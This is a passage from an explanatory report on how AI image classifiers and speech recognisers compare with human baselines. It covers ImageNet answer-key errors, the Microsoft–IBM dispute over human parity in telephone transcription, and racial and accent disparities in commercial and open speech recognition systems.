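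Their new key wasn't perfect either. Annotators rechecked the pictures where the new label contradicted both the original label and GPT-4o's, without knowing where each suggested label came from. For about half of these pictures, they replaced the new label with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it.

Vasudevan and colleagues at Google studied the models' mistakes most thoroughly. A panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large classifier made on the old pictures in Shankar and colleagues' key, sometimes doing extensive research. In one case, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the model was right.

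In 298 of the 676 cases (44%), the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the key was at fault. Not counting these as errors left 378 real mistakes and raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. Relying on the key alone would have nearly doubled the measured error rate.

But the panel judged about 41% of the remaining mistakes to be major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. The model called a tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle. It called a plate rack a dishwasher, apparently because many training pictures labeled "dishwasher" show stacked dishes and no machine. Major mistakes made up 23% of the original 676 and affected fewer than one picture in a hundred. Still, they are the kind of mistake a person would not make, and a better answer key does not remove them.

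The review could also miss errors, because the panel looked only at pictures on which a model disagreed with the answer key. If the key was wrong and the model gave the same wrong answer, nobody checked the picture, and the answer still counted as correct.

### Where the contest stands

Models have now passed E, the best person in Shankar and colleagues' study, on the old ImageNet photographs. Vasudevan and colleagues rescored E's answers using their corrected labels and compared them with those of two models from 2022 on the same 1,000 pictures.

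| | All categories | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soups (model) | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| ViT-3B (model) | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Person E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

The better model leads by about 12 pictures in 1,000, and its lead comes entirely from animals. On objects, E is ahead by about one picture, which is effectively a tie. The comparison is probably slightly biased towards the models, because the panel checked their mistakes for answers marked wrong unfairly but didn't check E's. Still, the claim that models outperform people, which was doubtful in 2015, had become true by 2022, at least for this test and these people.

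The human lead on ImageNetV2 is harder to update, because Vasudevan and colleagues did not rescore people on those pictures and FixRes is now an old model. The 2020 result shows that people could handle the switch to new pictures when the models of the day could not, but it doesn't show whether people would still beat a 2026 model.

Newer evidence on unfamiliar images favours the models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 19 students and 58 vision models on pictures distorted in six unusual ways. Earlier tests had used blur, noise and snow, but models trained on billions of web images have seen plenty of those, so they are no longer a distribution shift for these models. Li and colleagues instead rebuilt pictures out of tiny unrelated photographs, cut them into bent vertical strips, or covered them with stickers or geometric shapes. The students saw each picture for 2.5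 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 broad categories, such as "dog" or "boat".

The best models did far better than the best students when stickers, shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark squares covered the picture. On the other three distortions the two groups did about equally well, and on the most severe version of the vertical strips the students beat every model. Only a few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on such tests.

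These conditions are nearly the opposite of Shankar and colleagues'. With only 16 categories, the students didn't have to know dog breeds or remember a long list, but they had no time to study a difficult picture. Li and colleagues also compared the best student with the best model separately for each distortion and level of severity, so the best model could be a different one each time, and there were three times as many models as students to choose from. The result shows that some model can match people on each distortion, but not that a single model can match them on all of them.

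General-purpose models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are harder to compare with people because their scores depend so much on how researchers ask the question. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a sample of 625 ImageNet pictures. When it had to choose among four labels and the three wrong ones were random, it matched the original label 99.6% of the time. It scored 90.7% when the wrong labels were easy to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 categories. Researchers could therefore make the model appear better or worse than people by choosing the format.

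On related tasks, whether a model beats humans can depend on how the human score is calculated. *DistortBench* (2026) tests the ability to identify what is wrong with an image, such as the kind of distortion, rather than what it shows. The best of 18 models got 61.9% right, above the average person's 60.2% but below the 65.7% achieved by a majority vote of several people. The vote covered only 233 images, and its 95% interval runs from 59.4% to 71.5%, so it is uncertain whether the group really outperformed the model.

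People had a much clearer lead at reading deliberately mangled text. For *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), researchers fused or overlaid the written forms of English words and Chinese idioms. People recognised all of them, but no model got more than 20% of the English words, and most got under 5% of the idioms exactly right. The models tested included strong 2025 systems such as GPT-5, though later ones may read such text better.

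## The dispute over human parity in transcribing telephone calls

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recogniser transcribed telephone calls as accurately as professional transcribers. The transcribers worked for a commercial service and didn't know they were being tested. The next year researchers at IBM had the same recordings transcribed by people who did know and who worked much more carefully, and these people were more accurate than the software. Both companies used the same scoring rules, so most of the disagreement was about the human baseline.

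### Two kinds of telephone call

The recordings come from a test that NIST, the US standards agency, ran in 2000. The test has two parts of about 21,500 words each. Switchboard has 20 calls between strangers who were given a topic such as sports or politics, and CallHome has 20 calls between friends or relatives who talked about whatever they liked.

CallHome is harder for both people and machines because friends speak more casually than strangers, several people sometimes share one end of the line, and callers mention things that an outsider knows nothing about. One call includes the name "Bentsy", which Microsoft's transcribers wrote as "Bensi" seven times and IBM's best transcriber wrote as "Benji" ten times.

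The measure is word error rate, with some special rules. A transcriber may leave out a hesitation such as "uh" without penalty but has to write down "uh-huh". If a speaker stammers "I, I, I think", leaving out the repeated words counts as a mistake, although most readers would prefer the transcript without them.

For years researchers said that people transcribing telephone calls got about 4% of words wrong. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) traced this figure to a 1997 article that cited only a "personal communication" and gave no data. Better evidence came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings. Its transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1–4.5% of words in a similar set of calls from 2003 when they worked very carefully, and on 9.6% when they worked fast. According to *Disfluencies and Human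 Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019), 95% of the disagreements between careful transcribers were judgement calls about contractions, stammering, or fast or unclear speech. So even an excellent transcriber would probably differ from the reference transcript on a few words in every hundred.

### A week's work at a transcription service

Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings to a large transcription company every week. One person typed out each recording from scratch, and a second listened and corrected mistakes. One week the researchers added the NIST calls to the batch without comment, to measure professionals doing their normal work.

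The transcribers worked from the same audio as the machine, in short segments of one speaker at a time, usually a sentence or less. Separating the two voices made the job easier, but a transcriber who heard only "yeah, the second one" had no way to find out what the other person had asked.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Transcription service | 5.9% | 11.3% |

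The system's error rates were 5.9% and 11.1% when Microsoft first announced the result, and the researchers later revised them slightly. In the original version, the machine made about a dozen fewer mistakes than the human transcribers across all of Switchboard. "Achieving Human Parity" describes this as edging past the human benchmark, but Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, found no statistically significant difference on any of three tests, so the result supports a tie.

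Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on the system, explain that the team adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to match the answer key's spelling and formatting. They call this "cheating" in the transcribers' favour.

Microsoft claimed more in its public announcement than it had measured. It quoted its chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, saying "We've reached human parity", and wrote that a computer could now recognise the words in a conversation as well as a person would. Microsoft didn't mention that the human transcribers had heard isolated fragments on an ordinary working day, though it did acknowledge that background noise and a wider variety of voices still needed work.

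### IBM's transcribers

IBM's speech researchers, who were used to the old figure of 4%, thought the 5.9% human error rate looked high. For their paper *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), the transcription company Appen picked three native speakers of US English with good records on earlier projects and taught them the answer key's conventions. Each worked alone and listened to the recordings three or four times. A fourth, senior transcriber then listened once or twice more and corrected each version.

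The first pass took an estimated 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings. For 3.7 hours of calls, that is roughly 44 to 52 hours per transcriber, about twice as long as Karpathy spent on his 1,500 photographs.

| | Switchboard, before checking | Switchboard, after checking | CallHome, before checking | CallHome, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
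| Transcriber 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Average | 5.7% | 5.3% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

Saon and colleagues used Transcriber 2's error rates, 5.1% and 6.8%, as the measure of human performance. Their new system got 5.5% and 10.3%, the best machine results at the time. They concluded that no machine had reached human parity on either half of the test and called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

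On Switchboard, whether the systems outperformed humans depends on which transcriber they are compared with. IBM's system beat Transcriber 1 even after the senior colleague had corrected the transcripts, and Microsoft's beat Transcriber 1's uncorrected transcripts. On CallHome, both systems did worse than every transcriber, with error rates well above the highest human one, Transcriber 1's 8.7% before any checking.

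Reporting only the best transcriber, chosen by score on the test itself, favours people, just as choosing the best of many entries favoured Baidu. The average transcriber's scores after checking were 0.2 points worse on Switchboard and 0.6 points worse on CallHome. But luck probably explains little of Transcriber 2's lead. If IBM had chosen its transcriber by CallHome scores alone, it would have picked the same person and reported the same 5.1% on Switchboard. Choosing by Switchboard scores alone would likewise have left the CallHome result unchanged. If the three were equally good, though, one person would still come first on both about a third of the time. A fairer complaint is that 5.1% describes the best of three people whom Appen had already selected for their skill.

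### Why the people did so much better on CallHome

IBM's and Microsoft's human error rates for Switchboard were less than a percentage point apart. On CallHome, IBM's best transcriber had an error rate of 6.8% and Microsoft's transcription service had one of 11.3%, a difference of about 970 errors.

Saon and colleagues compared the two lists of mistakes and found that Microsoft's transcribers had left out far more words than Transcriber 2. They missed "I" 73 times, compared with 20 for Transcriber 2. The five words that each side missed most often were "I", "and", "it", "is" and "the". Microsoft's transcribers missed these 272 times in total and Transcriber 2 missed them 82 times, which accounts for about a fifth of the gap.

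IBM's team had told Stolcke and Droppo that its transcribers could hear the whole conversation, and the two suggested this as a reason. Someone who has listened to a family for five minutes gets used to how they talk and which names they use. That familiarity would help less on Switchboard, where strangers explain themselves to each other.

But the experiments differed in several other ways. IBM's transcribers knew the answer key's conventions, such as writing down every "I" in a stammer. They also listened more times, and they knew that the test was meant to measure their accuracy. No one has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

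### How much effort counts as human

Stolcke and Droppo accepted IBM's numbers but disputed what they meant. They counted a total of 12 to 18 listening passes by IBM's transcribers, and pointed out that people could do better still, for example if IBM had hired more transcribers or let them discuss the words they disagreed on. If human accuracy keeps rising with effort, somebody has to choose which level counts as parity, and Microsoft had chosen the standard of the transcription industry. Karpathy had made much the same argument about ImageNet, writing that human accuracy is a curve.

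Microsoft's threshold makes sense for a company deciding whether to replace its transcription service with software. It doesn't fit the announcement's claim, which was about how well a person recognises words. On CallHome, the service got many words wrong that a person could recognise with more context, more care or clearer instructions, as IBM's transcribers showed by transcribing them correctly.

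Xiong, Droppo and colleagues had made their claim more modest by the time the work appeared in a journal, changing the title from "Achieving Human Parity" to "Toward Human Parity". The earlier report's abstract described measuring "the human error rate" and finding that the system "has reached human parity". The abstract of *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* describes measuring "a human error rate" for "commercial bulk transcription", and no longer says that anyone has reached parity for the first time. It concludes that speech recognisers are "approximating human parity", provided that they have enough training data resembling the test. The human error rates and the phrase about edging past the human benchmark stayed the same.

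Saon and colleagues at IBM also softened their wording. In the first version of their abstract, they wrote that they had set out to verify Microsoft's claim, but in the published version they describe "trying to assess human performance".

Microsoft's speech group then tried to match IBM's number. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, August 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as Transcriber 2's. One improvement was that the system now used both speakers' earlier words to predict the next one, which gave it some of the context that Microsoft's own transcribers had lacked. In its announcement, Microsoft accepted 5.1% as the result of more careful human transcription and noted that people agree more on what was said when they take more care.

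This claim was much better than the one from 2016, because the human transcribers the system was compared with had tried hard. But it covered only half the test. Xiong and colleagues left the other half, CallHome, to future work. Microsoft's previous system had trailed Transcriber 2 by more than four points on CallHome.

### Speakers the machine had heard before

Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard half appear in the recordings that researchers use to train their systems, some in as many as eight calls. Any system trained on those recordings, including their own, might learn how these particular people pronounce words and do worse on anyone else. IBM's system averaged about 8% errors over six sets of test calls, compared with 5.5% on Switchboard.

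Stolcke and Droppo checked this by separating out the four speakers whom their system had never heard.

| | 36 speakers in the training data | 4 speakers not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| Transcription service | 6.0% | 7.7% |

The system did worse on the four unfamiliar speakers, but so did the transcribers, by almost exactly the same proportion. The transcribers had not trained on anybody's voice, so those speakers must have been harder to understand. Stolcke and Droppo concluded that the overlap between speakers in the training and test data had no major effect.

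This clever control answers the simplest version of the objection, but it compares only four people. The spread of scores that Stolcke and Droppo report implies a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for the comparison. The system could therefore have gained a point or two from knowing the voices without this test detecting it, and at the time a single point would have decided who was ahead.

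Later results do not fully answer the objection. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, reported an IBM system that combined four speech models and had error rates of 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. It beat Transcriber 2 on Switchboard and matched them on CallHome, four years after IBM's researchers had called this a distant dream. But it compared less well with the human figures on three other sets of telephone calls, collected for tests in 2002, 2003 and 2004.

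| Test | IBM's 2021 system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (2000) | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| CallHome (2000) | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2002 calls | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 2003 calls | 7.2% and 5.9% on the two parts | 4.5% |
| 2004 calls | 5.2% | 4.7% |

The system did best, relative to people, on the test with familiar speakers. Tüske and colleagues offer the overlap in speakers as one explanation of the Switchboard result. Another is that they had used the 2000 recordings to adjust how the system chose among possible transcripts, and a third is that the human error rate may have been too high. The table can't separate the first two explanations, since the system had both advantages on Switchboard. On calls that hadn't been used for the adjustment, people were still slightly ahead in 2021.

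### Equal scores and different mistakes

Two transcripts can have the same error rate but different mistakes. Stolcke and Droppo found a good deal of similarity between the mistakes of people and the machine. Speakers who were hard for people to transcribe tended to be hard for the machine too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome (1 would mean that the error rates rose and fell exactly together). Both made most of their mistakes on short words such as "and", "it" and "the".

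The most noticeable difference was that the machine often transcribed "uh" as "uh-huh", 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while the human transcribers did so four and five times. The two sound similar but have nearly opposite meanings. People say "uh" when they want to go on talking and "uh-huh" when they want the other person to carry on. Xiong and colleagues thought the training data might be to blame, because most of it came from fast transcribers who had been inconsistent about these words. The confusion added only about 0.2 points to the error rate.

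Stolcke and Droppo tested whether people could tell machine transcripts from human ones with a game on the exhibition floor of a speech research conference. The screen showed the reference transcript of an utterance beside the machine's version and the human one, with the mistakes highlighted. Players had to pick the human version. They were right in 188 of 353 rounds, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

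Most players had some background in speech technology, so they were not easy to fool. But each round showed a single utterance, often with only a word or two wrong, and technical problems prevented players from hearing the recording. A 95% interval for their success rate is about 48% to 58%. The game shows that a single mistake rarely reveals whether a person or a machine made it, but it did not test whether a whole transcript would.

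Over a whole transcript the differences are large, as the team's own breakdown of the October 2016 results shows.

| Errors per 100 words | Switchboard, machine | Switchboard, people | CallHome, machine | CallHome, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Missed word | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Added word | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| All errors | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

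The machine got more words wrong, while the people left more words out. Their totals were about equal because word error rate gives every mistake the same weight. If a missed word counted half as much as a wrong one, the people would have been ahead by about a quarter of a percentage point on Switchboard and by 1.5 percentage points on CallHome. Both this weighting and the usual one are arbitrary.

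Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, linguists at the University of Washington, later studied the same transcripts in more detail in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*. They sorted the words into three groups: function words such as "the", content words such as nouns and verbs, and conversational words such as "uh-huh", "um" and "oh". People missed over 13% of the conversational words on CallHome. The machine missed about a third as many, but it was 80% more likely than people to get a content word wrong and about three times as likely to insert one that nobody had said. In one case it transcribed "jazzercise" as "jazz exercise".

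Mansfield and colleagues don't think the missed "uh-huhs" show a weakness in human hearing. Listeners use such words to decide when to speak and to follow somebody who is correcting themselves, even if they don't notice the words enough to write them down. A machine that holds conversations has to recognise them explicitly before it can use them. The researchers therefore suggest that a machine may need to transcribe better than a person to converse as well as one.

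Their attempt to repeat the original scoring also shows how much the totals depend on small decisions. They could not reproduce Microsoft's error rates because the published papers didn't explain in detail how the team had cleaned up the transcripts. Under their own cleaning rules, which counted a contraction such as "don't" as one word, the machine's error rate was 6.9% on Switchboard and 12.9% on CallHome, compared with 7.0% and 14.0% for people. Two of the three significance tests still showed no significant difference, but the third now showed one in the machine's favour.

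### A corrected answer key

The treatment of contractions mattered a great deal. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, found that a script supplied with the test had rewritten every contraction in the answer key as separate words, so that "I'm" always became "I am". They hired a professional linguist to listen to the calls again and correct the key, and most of the corrections restored what the speakers had actually said. They then changed several scoring rules, and rescored IBM's 2021 system after each step.

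| Scoring method (each row adds to the one before) | IBM's 2021 system |
|---|---|
| Original answer key and rules | 4.63% |
| Newer official lists of equivalent words | 4.39% |
| Corrected transcripts | 2.72% |
| Contractions can match in either form | 2.63% |
| "Uh" and "uh-huh" left out of the machine's transcript, with no penalty | 2.37% |
| Each side of a call scored as one long stretch | 2.30% |

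About half of the system's apparent mistakes disappeared, mostly because of the corrected transcripts. Vasudevan and colleagues found much the same with their image classifier. When a system's error rate is only a few per cent, flaws in the answer key can account for much of it.

Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts of the same calls from commercial services. The two best, from Rev.com and TranscribeMe, had error rates of 4.84% and 4.33% on the corrected key. IBM's system made about half as many mistakes as either. It also did better on the study's other two measures, the share of transcribed words that are correct and the share of spoken words transcribed correctly. Its lead therefore doesn't come only from people skipping words.

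The study's design helped both people and machines in some ways. The linguist correcting the key could consult the human transcripts but not the machines', which probably favoured people a little. The human transcribers also had both sides of each call. But the IBM system received recordings already cut into utterances at the right places, which would not happen in ordinary use. Faria and colleagues measured the effect of this help on five other systems, and the largest gain was 1.33 points. IBM's lead over the better human service was 2.03 points, so the help is unlikely to explain all of it.

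Microsoft's 2016 claim that a machine could match a commercial transcription service on Switchboard was therefore clearly true of the best system of 2021. Ordinary commercial software had nearly caught up as well. Without any help splitting up the recordings, Microsoft's public speech service had an error rate of 4.50%, between those of the two human services. It cost about three cents a minute, while the human services cost $1.25 and $2.75.

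The same purchases support Stolcke and Droppo's argument about effort. TranscribeMe's 4.33% error rate came from its "verbatim" service. Its "first draft" service, at 79 cents a minute, had an error rate of 12.95%. Of the words each transcript contained, 97.5% were correct in the verbatim version and 97.3% in the draft, but the draft left out many more words. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the draft didn't label the speakers and the researchers had to merge the two sides of each call. Still, the company's human error rate on the same calls apparently depended on which service the customer ordered.

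Faria and colleagues did not rescore IBM's transcribers from 2017, so the system's 2.30% and the best human error rate, Transcriber 2's 5.1%, come from different answer keys and are not directly comparable. If correcting the key helped Transcriber 2 as much as it helped the machine, Transcriber 2's error rate would drop to between 2.5% and 2.8%. The machine would still be ahead, but by less than half a percentage point, on calls where most of the speakers were also in its training data. The correction might also have helped one side more than the other, as it did with the models on ImageNet. Nobody has published a corrected score for a careful transcriber on Switchboard, and the linguist's corrections did not cover CallHome.

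## Speech recognition for speakers and recordings unlike the test

The error rates in the dispute over telephone calls were averages over everyone in the test. A recogniser can match people on average and still work far worse for some speakers than for others. Suppose 90% of the speakers in a test have a 4% error rate and the other 10%, who speak a different dialect, have a 14% error rate. If everyone says the same number of words,

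average error = 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%

A developer who sees only the 5% average has no reason to suspect a problem. The average can improve while recognition gets worse for dialect speakers. If a new version gets 3% of words wrong for the majority and 20% for dialect speakers, the average drops to 4.7%.

A gap in error rates between groups doesn't by itself refute a parity claim. If professional transcribers got 6% of words wrong for both groups, the first version of this system would have an error rate one point lower than theirs overall but eight points higher on the dialect. If they instead got 16% wrong on the dialect, the system would be more accurate than they were for both groups. Testing a parity claim therefore requires a human baseline for each group, which few studies have.

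### Interviews with Black and white Americans

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested the commercial speech recognisers of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white speakers. The interviews with Black speakers came from a collection featuring people who speak, to varying degrees, African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own pronunciation and grammar. The interviews with white speakers came from a similar collection made in California. The researchers compared the recognisers' output with transcripts that human experts had made of both collections.

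The researchers cut out clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. Because age and gender also affect how well recognisers work, the researchers then matched the two collections on both, and on clip length. They used a statistical model to estimate from these three factors how likely each clip was to come from a Black speaker, paired clips from the two collections that had almost the same estimate, and dropped the rest. That left 2,141 clips of 73 Black speakers and 2,141 clips of 42 white speakers, 19.8 hours in all.

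On average, the five systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least, with 45% and 23%. The average error rate was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

The averages understate how often the transcripts were unusable. If we call a transcript unusable when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the clips of Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

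Error rates also varied a lot between places. A linguist went through 50 clips from each of the three places where the Black speakers lived and counted dialect features, such as dropped consonants and the missing "is" in "he a pastor".

| Place | Speakers | Dialect features per 100 words | Median error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 8.8 | 31% |
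| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 4.7 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | not counted | 15% |

The systems did almost as well for Black speakers in Rochester, who used the fewest dialect features, as they did for white Californians. The systems' difficulty therefore seems to be with the dialect, and a Black speaker who uses little of it may hardly notice the problem.

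### Pronunciation, grammar or the recording

Speech recognisers of that period usually had two parts. An acoustic model related sounds to possible words, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which part caused the gap.

A limited vocabulary was not to blame. Google's system, for example, had at least 98.7% of the words that the Black speakers used in its vocabulary, and 98.6% of the white speakers' words. For grammar, the researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that a language model considers reasonable at each point:

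perplexity = exp(−average log-probability that the model gave to each word actually spoken)

GPT-2, a public language model, had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers'. Lower perplexity means that the words were easier for the model to predict, so the Black speakers' words should have been easier. But the companies' language models were secret, and GPT-2 was only a stand-in. It also had trouble with the dialect's grammar. Its perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". Such constructions were rare, about one for every two clips that the linguist examined, so an average over all the words could easily hide their effect.

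The best evidence comes from 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age happened to say the same short phrase, such as "and my mother was a".

| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The systems still made about twice as many mistakes for Black speakers as for white speakers saying identical phrases. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were the main source of the gap, probably because the companies had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers. The average gap was about 10 percentage points on these phrases, compared with about 16 on the full clips, so other causes may also have contributed.

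The comparison between Black and white speakers also can't separate the effect of a speaker's voice from the effect of the recording. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004, while all the others were digital. Tape can't explain the whole gap in error rates, because the digital recordings of Black speakers in Washington had a median error rate of 31%. Regional accents could also have contributed, because the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California.

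Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, removed both of these differences by using recordings of 16 people from Washington State, made under the same conditions. The speakers read single words in the phrase "write ___ today". Four commercial systems, tested in 2022, had an average error rate of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap was 10 points for Apple's and Google's systems, 2 for Amazon's, and zero for IBM's. Mexican American speakers had the highest average error rate, 23%, and members of the Yakama, a Native American people, had 21%. Each group had only four speakers, so the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable, but regional accents and recording conditions can't explain them.

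*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) examined conversations between patients and nurses during home care. Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. That gap is similar in size to the one Koenecke and colleagues found.

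### Whether people transcribe the dialect better

Koenecke and colleagues had no human baseline, because they scored the systems against human transcripts. The transcribers had marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the Black speakers' clips and 11% of the white speakers', which is the only hint of how well people understood each group. People may have found the Black speakers a little harder to understand, or the two projects may have used the mark differently.

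*Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) is the best source for a human baseline on African American English. The study tested 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, a third of the city's official pool. Nine native speakers of the dialect recorded 83 sentences each, and the reporters heard every sentence twice in clear audio. In a blog post of the same name, Jones and Kalbfeld report that the reporters got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences right. One reporter transcribed "He don't eat meat" as "He's bindling me". All of them had to be certified as 95% accurate, but mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

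These professionals got about 17% of words wrong and the five machines tested by Koenecke and colleagues averaged 35%, but the tests were too different for a fair comparison. Jones and colleagues chose sentences for their dialect grammar and played them without context, whereas the machines were tested on ordinary conversation with much less of that grammar. The machines of 2020 were almost certainly worse than careful experts, who had produced usable transcripts of the same interviews. It is unknown whether they were also worse than a court reporter working at normal speed. Human parity was therefore unproven for speakers of this dialect, and comparing machines with the 5% human error rate on telephone calls could not have proved it.

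### People and machines on the same difficult recordings

Studies that give people and machines the same recordings have mostly used noisy or foreign-accented speech, and the machines have sometimes done better. Many tested Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, compared it with professional transcription services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. The human services were better by only a fraction of a percentage point.

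In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) tested native speakers of British English and several recognisers on sentences played in noise, some of them spoken by talkers wearing cotton face masks. According to the University of Zurich's announcement, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, a later version of Whisper, large-v3, beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they tied. The listeners beat wav2vec 2.0, an older system from Meta. When people missed part of a sentence, they tended to write down a fragment, but Whisper was more likely to fill the gap with something completely wrong, which is harder for a reader to notice than a gap.

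Whisper also did well with foreign accents. *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* tested four recognisers on people speaking a second language, and found that only Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners. Again, Whisper's answers differed considerably from the listeners', especially in heavy noise.

People outperformed Whisper in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025), which measured how loud speech had to be, relative to the noise, for a listener to get half the words right. On unpredictable sentences in US English, the researchers rated the largest Whisper model as "mildly hearing impaired". In German, it needed speech to be another 4.9 decibels louder, or about three times as powerful. In echoing rooms, it trailed people by at least 5.9 decibels, about four times the power. Differences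 in the sentences, noise and listeners might explain why these results conflict with Patman and Chodroff's. A claim that Whisper hears better than people in noise should at least specify the language and the type of room.

Comparisons with humans also depend on which people listen. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* compared Whisper with blind, sighted and hearing-impaired listeners on Arabic speech in noise. In the heaviest noise, blind listeners got 85% of words right, sighted listeners 60% and hearing-impaired listeners 25%. Whisper missed fewer words than any group, but it added more words that weren't spoken than the blind and sighted listeners did. The study's error table is inconsistent with its accuracy figures (the blind listeners' average error is higher than their error in the heaviest noise), so only the broad pattern is usable.

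A machine most clearly outperformed human listeners on recordings of a single patient with severely slurred speech. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* describes a recogniser adapted to this patient, which identified the intended word in 680 of 936 recordings (73%). Twelve rehabilitation professionals averaged 57%, though each judged only 26 recordings and the best also scored 73%. General-purpose recognisers may do far worse on such speech because they are not adapted to the speaker.

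### Which gaps have narrowed

Newer recognisers make fewer mistakes for nearly everyone, but the gaps between groups have closed only in some cases. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine public models. To compare results by race, it used about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences, so differences in wording could not affect the result. To compare results by accent, it used recordings of volunteers reading aloud.

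| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Indian accent | US accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 17.6% | 11.5% |
| Whisper-medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 5.8% |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models. In Whisper, the gap between Black and white speakers shrank from 8.1 percentage points in the small version to 0.8 in the largest, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the gap was 5.7 points. Qwen still made fewer mistakes for Black speakers than Whisper did, but its gap was wider because it improved on Whisper even more for white speakers. Qwen's average error rate of 4.7% on this test obscures its 8.5%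 rate for Black speakers, much as the average did in the invented example.

The largest Whisper model did worse than the smallest on Indian accents. About half of its errors on those accents were words that nobody had said, and many came from loops in which it repeated a phrase such as "the 1st day of". Qwen's error rates for Indian and US accents differed by only 2 points, but moderate background noise raised its error rate for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3% and did not raise it for Canadian accents. A small gap between accents in quiet recordings may therefore widen in noisy ones.

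*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) looked for a trend in the gap between accents across 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. On each of eight sets of recordings, it compared error rates for a standard US or British accent with those for the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points. It shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight sets, and on one of those, each of the last few releases widened it again. MMS, which Meta built to cover more languages, did 65 points worse than an earlier system on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

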